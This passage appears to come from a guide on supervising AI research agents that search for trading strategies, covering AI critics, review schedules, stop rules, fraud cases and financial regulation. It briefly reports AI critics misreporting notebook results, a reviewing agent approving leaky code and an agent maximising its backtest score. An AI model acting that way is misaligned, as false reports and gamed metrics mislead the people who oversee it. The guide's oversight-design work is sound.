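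The researcher tested the critic on 25 notebooks (files that combine code and results) with planted defects and 25 clean ones. The critic caught 20 of the defects and raised four false alarms. It found all five cases of look-ahead and all five missing trading costs, but only three of the five cases where the test period was conveniently chosen. With so few notebooks, the true catch rate could be from about 60% to 90%.

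If these rates hold and 30 of a night's 300 candidates have a defect, the critic catches 24 of them and wrongly flags about 43 of the 270 sound ones. A person would need 11 hours to check all 67 flags. Discarding every flagged candidate takes less time and lowers the share with a defect from 10% to about 2.6%, and the agent can produce more candidates to replace them. The loss of 43 sound candidates matters more if good ideas are rare.

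A critic can also misreport what it read. On long notebooks, the currency critic sometimes wrote confident summaries that contradicted the numbers. These errors almost stopped when the researcher required the critic to quote the relevant output word for word, with line references.

Giving agents separate roles does not remove the weaknesses they share. The project used Claude Opus both to propose ideas and to criticise results, and Claude Sonnet to write the code. The case study describes the failures of its various checks as largely uncorrelated, but gives no measurements to support this. In AQuA, by contrast, a reviewing agent approved code that used the whole day's volume at midday, before that total was known.

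An operator can measure how often two critics miss the same defects by giving both the same set of planted defects. If each misses 20% and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one defect in 25. If both miss four in 25, the second critic adds very little. Using models from different companies may help, though they may have learned from similar text. Programs that enforce date limits on data fail for different reasons than language models do, so they are usually a better second check than another language model.

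Evidence from ordinary software also favours keeping people involved. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. It also found that the AI suggestions developers adopted added more complexity. Developers may have dismissed some good suggestions because they came from a machine, so the gap does not measure quality alone.

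### One person and four agents

Bracket22, a one-person trading firm, puts many of these ideas into practice. According to 华尔街见闻, Brian Kelly keeps the specialist agents, including a critic called Doocy, apart so that each forms a view before the others can influence it. He has also linked past research, trades and emails in a searchable archive so he can trace a trade back to the original reasoning.

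The coordinating agent, Houston, is a weak point in this arrangement. If it leaves out an objection from Doocy, Kelly may never learn of it. He could guard against this by reading Doocy's original text for every trade above a certain size, and for a few smaller ones at random.

Hedgeweek's *Bracket22’s AI-only hedge fund model cuts costs*, which summarises a CNBC report, says Kelly estimates that the agents have made him at least ten times more productive. If he works the same hours and reviews ten times as much research, he can give each item only a tenth of the attention. Neither account reports how often Doocy has changed Kelly's mind, so outsiders can't judge how much the critic contributes.

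Kelly also has no colleague who can refuse him. This concerns no one else while he trades only his own money, but the design would not work well at a firm with clients. 华尔街见闻 adds that Doocy faces no consequences for a bad objection, unlike a partner on an investment committee.

Reviewers need practice as well as authority. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a study in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent. A firm whose junior analysts never build a factor themselves may later have nobody able to review one. Having each reviewer occasionally rebuild a factor by hand is slow, but it maintains that skill.

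### AXA Rosenberg and an approval without the facts

Two cases without language models show how a review can be formally in place and still fail. AXA Rosenberg managed client money with a computer model that chose investments largely without human interaction. This account follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), which the firm accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

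One part of the model estimated risks such as exposure to a single industry, and another, the optimizer, used those estimates to build portfolios. In April 2007, two programmers linked a new version of the risk model to the optimizer. Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert them, so a value of 5% could arrive as 0.05 instead of 5. As a result, the optimizer gave those risks too little weight.

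Nobody independently checked the programmers' work, and simulations did not reveal the error. An employee found it in June 2009 while comparing the model with its next version. The firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately, according to the SEC (2011). In September the investment committee approved a change that would correct the error, but some members did not know it existed. Clients learned of it in April 2010. The error had affected 608 portfolios and cost them about $217 million.

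The committee's approval gave little protection because the proposal left out the most important fact. Any proposed change to a research agent's code or rules should name the fault it repairs and list the results the fault may have affected. The reviewer should refuse a proposal that describes a repair as an improvement.

Before the discovery, clients had complained that their portfolios held too much of certain industries, one of the risks the optimizer was underweighting. Regularly comparing actual and intended industry exposure could have caught the problem without anyone reading the code.

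The case also shows why staff need a way to report problems without going through the person in charge. The firm's policy required them to report such problems to senior managers if the potential loss exceeded $100,000. One executive argued for telling the chief executive, as the SEC (2012) later acknowledged, but Rosenberg's instruction prevailed for months. The settlement required an anonymous reporting system. An operator can give a similar channel to everyone who works with a research agent and send its reports to someone outside the research team.

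### Two Sigma and the settings outside the seal

At the hedge fund Two Sigma, the weakness was in control over who could change model settings. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, a model developer there, secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. He had presented the models as producing new forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them copy forecasts from other models at the firm. The SEC says the harm to some clients was at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid, and that Wu gained millions of dollars in pay.

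Two Sigma kept its model code in a file that only its engineers could update. But staff could freely read and change a database that held the parameters of some live models, as Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports. Employees knew of the weakness by March 2019, and the firm took more than four years to address it.

The same gap can arise in a sealed evaluator whose hash covers the code but not a separate settings file. The approval has to cover both, and the trading software should not run if either has changed. A second safeguard is to compare the live models' forecasts with one another every day. If a supposedly new model suddenly has a correlation of 0.98 with an old one, the cause could be misconduct or an agent rediscovering the same factor, and someone should investigate in either case.

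Wu's alleged motive also matters when choosing reviewers. Someone whose bonus grows with every promoted model should not have the deciding vote on promotion. The same applies to someone who runs a research agent and gets credit for its findings.

### The case against human discretion

Some investors argue for reducing human influence rather than placing it better. Quantitative firms have long tried to remove human whims from trading. News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots* quotes Apoorva Mehta, founder of the fund Abundance, who says people can follow only so many opportunities and make only so many good decisions. He says the fund has beaten several indexes but would not name them, so its results do little to settle the question.

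*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper about software, argues that human review of AI-written code provides no genuine assurance and only creates a queue. Review does create a queue, and deep errors are hard to find by reading. But the argument is weaker for decisions such as opening a holdout, where the reviewer judges whether the test is worth using up the holdout and doesn't need to read every line.

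A more serious, statistical objection is that a reviewer who chooses among finished results is conducting another search. Suppose three worthless strategies have each completed a one-year holdout test, and the reviewer promotes the one that looks best. Its expected measured Sharpe ratio is about 0.85, although its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Waiving a gate for a strategy with an appealing story or asking the agent for one more variant has a similar effect. The trial count rarely includes these choices.

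It is best to let reviewers refuse a candidate that has passed every gate but not approve one that has failed. A reviewer's mistake can then make the firm miss an opportunity, but it cannot make the firm invest in a candidate that failed a test. Each refusal should also cite a reason written down in advance, because refusing a candidate on the grounds that "it lost money in 2020" fits the selection to past data.

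Refusals can still introduce bias, for example if a reviewer dislikes unfamiliar ideas. The firm can track refused candidates on paper and compare their later returns with those of accepted ones. A difference in returns may take many years to detect, but a reviewer who refuses nearly everything from one family of ideas will stand out much sooner.

### Rules for stopping

People hesitate to stop a system that seems to be working, so the firm should decide in advance what will stop it. The thresholds below are examples for an agent that tests 300 candidates a night, of which about three normally pass.

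| Event | What stops | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A changed contract or a broken ledger | The agent | An independent reviewer records the cause and the repair |
| A backtest missing from the ledger | Holdouts and promotions | The operator corrects the count and reapplies the gates |
| Nine or more passes in one night | The agent | Someone checks the best results for leaks |
| More than four findings waiting for review | New searches | The queue falls to two |
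| Two planted faults missed in a row | That reviewer's approvals | A second person rechecks approvals since the last fault caught |
| A suspected error in a rule that trades | Any increase in its capital | Someone outside the research team decides what to do |

If passes are independent and average three a night, nine or more will occur by chance about once in 260 nights. Near-copies tend to pass together, so false alarms will be more frequent in practice. A false alarm usually does little harm, because a research agent that sits idle for a morning loses only some searching. Stopping a strategy that already trades costs money, however, because its positions have to be sold.

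The limit on how many findings can await review keeps the agent from setting the pace of review. Without it, reviewers facing a queue will probably spend less time on each finding.

The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cutting off its access to the evaluator. Anyone on the team should be able to trigger the stop, but restarting the agent should require two people, including one who doesn't run it.

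### A worked review schedule

Suppose the agent runs five nights a week and tests 1,500 candidates, and about 15 pass the gates. The system removes near-copies, discards anything an AI critic flags, and sends at most three findings to a reviewer. A colleague adds a fourth finding with a planted fault, and the system secretly marks that finding so that nobody can promote it.

| When | Task | Total time |
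|---|---|---|
| Daily | One person reads the exceptions and the trial counts | 15 minutes |
| Weekly | One person checks 12 random trials, including failures | 2 hours |
| Weekly | An independent reviewer examines the four findings | 4 hours |
| Monthly | One person traces an accepted factor back through memory | 2 hours |
| Quarterly | Two people review the contract and any new data or vocabulary | 6 hours |
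| Quarterly | Two people decide whether to open a holdout | 4 hours |
| Quarterly | Two people decide on promotion and capital | 10 hours |

This averages a little over nine hours a week, compared with 250 hours for spending ten minutes on every candidate. Memory resets and emergency stops take additional time. The random checks cover 60 trials in five weeks, which is enough to detect a 5% error rate fairly reliably.

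The reviewer can divide the hour for each finding as follows:

1. For 15 minutes, read the hypothesis and the code without the results, and write down what the factor should do.
2. For 20 minutes, check the code against the hypothesis and look up when each input became available.
3. For 15 minutes, open the results, the number of trials and the critic's objections.
4. In the last ten minutes, read the agent's rationale and record a decision with its reason.

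The planted faults also measure how well the reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches all 13 in a quarter, we can be 95% confident that their true catch rate for faults of that kind is at least 79%. The colleague who prepares the faults should vary the type, or the reviewer will learn to look for only one kind.

If the operator doubles the number of candidates, the reviewer should still receive no more than four findings a week. The gates therefore have to become stricter, which the larger number of trials would require anyway.

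## Meeting supervisory and legal requirements

A firm can choose its own review schedule, but the law requires some records and approvals. These requirements depend on the type of firm and how it uses the agent's findings. Few rules apply while an agent only tests formulas on past data. More apply once the firm advises clients or manages their money, and the most detailed rules cover orders sent to a market.

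| Firm | Research only | Advice or client money | Live orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | Safe and sound operation | Fiduciary duties to clients | Model risk principles for the formula it relies on |
| US broker-dealer | Supervision of its business | Rules on recommendations and research reports | Market access rule, order records |
| US investment adviser or fund manager | Policies against misuse of inside information | Fiduciary duty, compliance programme, books and records | A record of each order |
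| EU or UK trading firm | Law on inside information | Rules on advice and portfolio management | Algorithmic trading rules, if a computer sets the terms of orders |
| Person trading their own money | Law on inside information | None, without clients | Law on market manipulation, the broker's limits |

An agent that searches the web or buys unusual datasets may pick up inside information, meaning facts that a company has not published, as early as its first iteration. Backtests will not expose the problem, because inside information does predict returns. The simplest protection is an approved list of data sources that records where each one comes from.

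Regulators are revising several of these regimes, so a firm should confirm the details in the current text of each rule.

### US banks

Banks tested their models under 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced it with a shorter document. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the same text as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

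A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover a research agent, but it may cover a formula that the agent discovers. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it excludes simple arithmetic. A single ranking of stocks by volume growth might count as arithmetic. A portfolio model that combines twelve such rankings into a forecast of returns probably would not, whether a person or an agent proposed the rankings.

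For a formula within scope, the guidance describes these practices:

- a clear statement of the model's purpose before development
- validation, normally before first use, that covers both the design and the results
- "effective challenge" by experts who have the knowledge, the independence and the standing to force a change
- monitoring after approval
- an assessment of combined risk where several models share data or assumptions, as an agent's near-copies do.

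The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators write that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this is a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it were law. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

Other duties still apply to the agent. The guidance leaves the agent's controls to the bank's own risk management and governance. *Bank AI Audits*, from the compliance site Regulatory Council, adds that data security standards and guidance on outside suppliers apply whether or not a system counts as a model. It warns that a bank may exclude a tool from model risk management and then assign it to nobody else. This could easily happen to a research agent, since it holds no customer accounts and makes no trades.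 The bank can avoid this by naming an owner and writing down why it considers the agent out of scope.

In April the regulators also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". On 9 July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, does not include it. The OCC would normally announce a joint request there, so the regulators have probably not issued it.

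The OCC has written a guide for its own examiners, which it announced on 4 November in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The guide itself (OCC, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" covers the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, following an executive order that adopted the new name. The guide mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and it includes market activities.

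The OCC's main principle is that controls can become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. By that standard, an agent that can only submit formulas to a sealed evaluator belongs in a low tier, but it would move up if it could change a formula that is already trading.

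The guide separates two kinds of human control, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, and a person "on the loop" watches and has the practical ability to intervene. The law firm also lists what a bank may document before deployment: what the agent is and is not for, who may start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when someone must review or suspend it. A campaign contract covers some of this, but usually not the last two items.

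Banks can use the guide to see what examiners may ask, but it creates no requirements for them. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

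In August the OCC finalized a rule on unsafe or unsound practices, which affects banks that rely on the limits of enforcement because examiners can still act on those grounds. In September it proposed new guidance on third-party risk, which affects banks that rent a language model from an outside company, and in November it extended the comment period.

### US broker-dealers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for US broker-dealers. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, first states that these rules are technologically neutral and apply to AI as they do to any other tool. It then offers a long list of things that firms "may want to consider", which readers can easily mistake for rules.

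| Topic | What binds the firm | What FINRA suggests considering |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business (Rule 3110) | Supervision specific to the type of agent, with human review at chosen points |
| Records | Existing record-keeping rules | Logs of prompts and outputs, and of which model version ran when |
| Scope | Existing rules and securities laws, even if an agent does the work | Limits on the agent's access, actions and decisions |
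| Auditability | No separate rule for agents | Ways to track what the agent did and decided |

The suggestions still matter. If an agent exceeds its authority and the firm had set no limits, the firm will find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonably designed, because FINRA had described that risk. FINRA also warns that long chains of reasoning are difficult to trace, and that an agent with a badly designed reward may make decisions that harm investors. An agent that maximises its backtest score is an example of the second problem.

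In January 2026 FINRA added observations from conversations with its members. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists six types of agent that firms are beginning to explore, including agents for customer conversations, software development and fraud detection. The trade execution agent is the closest to a research agent. It analyses markets and generates strategies, but it also carries out the trades. Ruppert states that the observations create no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

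Three rules of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) matter more once a finding leaves the research team:

- Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, dates from 2010. A broker-dealer that gives anyone access to an exchange must have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like errors. The broker-dealer generally has to control these limits itself, and its chief executive certifies them every year. An agent must therefore have no way to change them.
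- Regulation AC requires the analyst behind a published research report to certify that it reflects the analyst's own views. The regulation defines an analyst as a natural person, so an agent cannot sign. A person who signs for it needs to understand the finding well enough to hold it as a view.
- Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers store records. Since 2022 they have been able to keep electronic records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with a time-stamped trail of every change. The rule covers specified business records and does not list failed backtests.

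The SEC's plans for 2026 include possible revisions to broker-dealer record-keeping rules, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

### US advisers and funds

Most US hedge fund managers are legally investment advisers, and the larger ones register with the SEC. Rule 206(4)-7 requires a registered adviser to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. The rule does not mention AI, so the adviser decides what to include about agents in its policies. But if those policies require two people to approve every promotion, an examiner can check whether they did.

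Rule 204-2 lists the records that an adviser must keep, in most cases for five years after the end of the financial year of the last entry. One of them is a memorandum of each order, which must identify the person who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. Both must be people connected with the adviser. When the idea came from an agent, the safest course is to name whoever approved its promotion and make sure that person knows they are named.

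The SEC's recordkeeping rule for investment advisers does not require them to record every strategy they test. They must keep the working papers behind any performance figure they advertise, but these show how the figure was calculated, not how many other strategies the adviser tried first. An adviser that advertises the best of 4,000 backtests without disclosing that number could have complete working papers and still mislead investors, which the law forbids separately. Since its 2020 revision, the SEC's marketing rule has also treated backtests as hypothetical performance, which advisers may show only if their policies ensure that it suits the intended audience.

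More detailed instructions may not come soon. The SEC's director of investment management has told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

### The EU, the UK and Singapore

EU rules on algorithmic trading apply to a firm if an algorithm sets terms of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Software that automatically trades a formula produced by an agent meets this definition, but the agent itself does not if it only gives the formula to a portfolio manager who places orders by hand.

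The detailed requirements are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6. As adopted, it requires a firm to test an algorithm away from live markets, to have a designated person approve its deployment and every substantial update, to set limits on order size and price, and to be able to cancel all open orders at once. The firm must also assess its own systems every year. If a research agent could rewrite a live formula, each substantial revision would need approval, which the firm could give as part of its promotion decision.

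In a 2024 statement on AI in services to retail investors, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) wrote that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement doesn't cover funds for professional investors, but nothing in the trading rules suggests that management's responsibility is different for those funds.

The UK kept a version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including a regime that assigns responsibilities to named people. Firms must certify each year that people in certain roles, including those who approve trading algorithms, are fit to perform them.

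In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk, including the risk from AI agents explicitly. The guidelines would ask firms to list their uses of AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and apply controls in proportion to that rating. Such guidelines are not law in Singapore, but the regulator considers how well a firm follows them when it judges the firm's risk.

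The EU's AI Act probably does not impose its logging and human oversight duties on investment research. Those duties apply to high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use. In finance, the list adopted in 2024 covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not include stock selection or trading, though the European Commission can add uses.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The date doesn't affect an agent that only searches for factors, but a bank that uses the same software to assess borrowers needs to know which date is in force.

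### From search to trade: who needs which record

Suppose a registered US adviser runs a hedge fund. In March 2027 the adviser's agent finds a volume factor after 4,000 trials. Two people promote the factor in September 2028, the fund trades it automatically through a broker, and the adviser retires it in June 2031. The last column lists the person or firm that should be able to produce and explain the record.

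| Record | Source of the duty | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and licence of each dataset | The adviser's policies on inside information | Chief compliance officer |
| Campaign contract, trial ledger, model versions | No specific rule | Head of research |
| Promotion decision, with the tested code and the reasons | The adviser's own compliance policies | The two people who approved it |
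| Memorandum of each order | Rule 204-2 | The people it names |
| Pre-trade limits and their yearly certification | Market access rule | The broker and its chief executive |
| Working papers for any performance shown to investors | Rule 204-2 and the marketing rule | Chief compliance officer |
| Yearly review of the compliance policies | Rule 206(4)-7 | Chief compliance officer |

The records in the second row hold most of the evidence on whether the factor was ever sound, and they are the only ones that no rule specifically requires. If an investor later claims that the adviser traded on a fluke, the ledger can show that the adviser counted 4,000 trials and applied a gate that allowed for them, while the order memoranda will show only that the trades took place.

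If the adviser's financial year ends in December, it must keep the last order memoranda until the end of 2036. It should keep the 2027 ledger until then too, almost ten years after the search, because the ledger explains those orders. By then the provider will probably have withdrawn the language model, so the adviser will have only the responses it stored.

The adviser as a firm remains legally responsible, however it divides duties internally. The SEC pursued firms and people for faults in models in the AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma cases. An agent can't pay a fine or lose a licence, and a supplier's contract may limit what the firm can recover from the supplier. Insurance may not cover the remaining losses either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative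 AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies left significant gaps in cover.

### Neutral rules or rules for agents?

Supporters of technology-neutral rules argue that regulators already have the tools they need. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, writes that examiners can already use existing tools to check that AI systems operate safely. A rule about consequences also stays relevant when the technology changes, and a firm can't avoid it by calling its agent something else. A rule written for agents would need a definition, and researchers still disagree about whether a trading bot counts as a research agent. Specific rules could also burden harmless uses. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of those uses.

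The argument against neutral rules is that they assume a human employee. Ruppert works for a regulator with neutral rules, but he acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. A firm can comply with the order memorandum requirement by filling in a name, even if the named person never understood the trade. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the banking agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance.

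Critics also doubt that general duties will be effective if examiners hesitate to enforce them. In October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her concern was wider than research agents, but the same limits would apply to an examiner who found a bank trading on an agent's results without counting the trials behind them.

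The clearest gap in the US rules is that an adviser can show investors a backtest without recording how many others it tried. People can also run too many backtests, though more slowly than research agents. A rule requiring advisers to record and disclose the number of trials behind any advertised backtest would therefore apply equally to human analysts and agents. Regulators would still have to define what counts as a trial, and firms would have an incentive to run their searches where nobody counts the trials.
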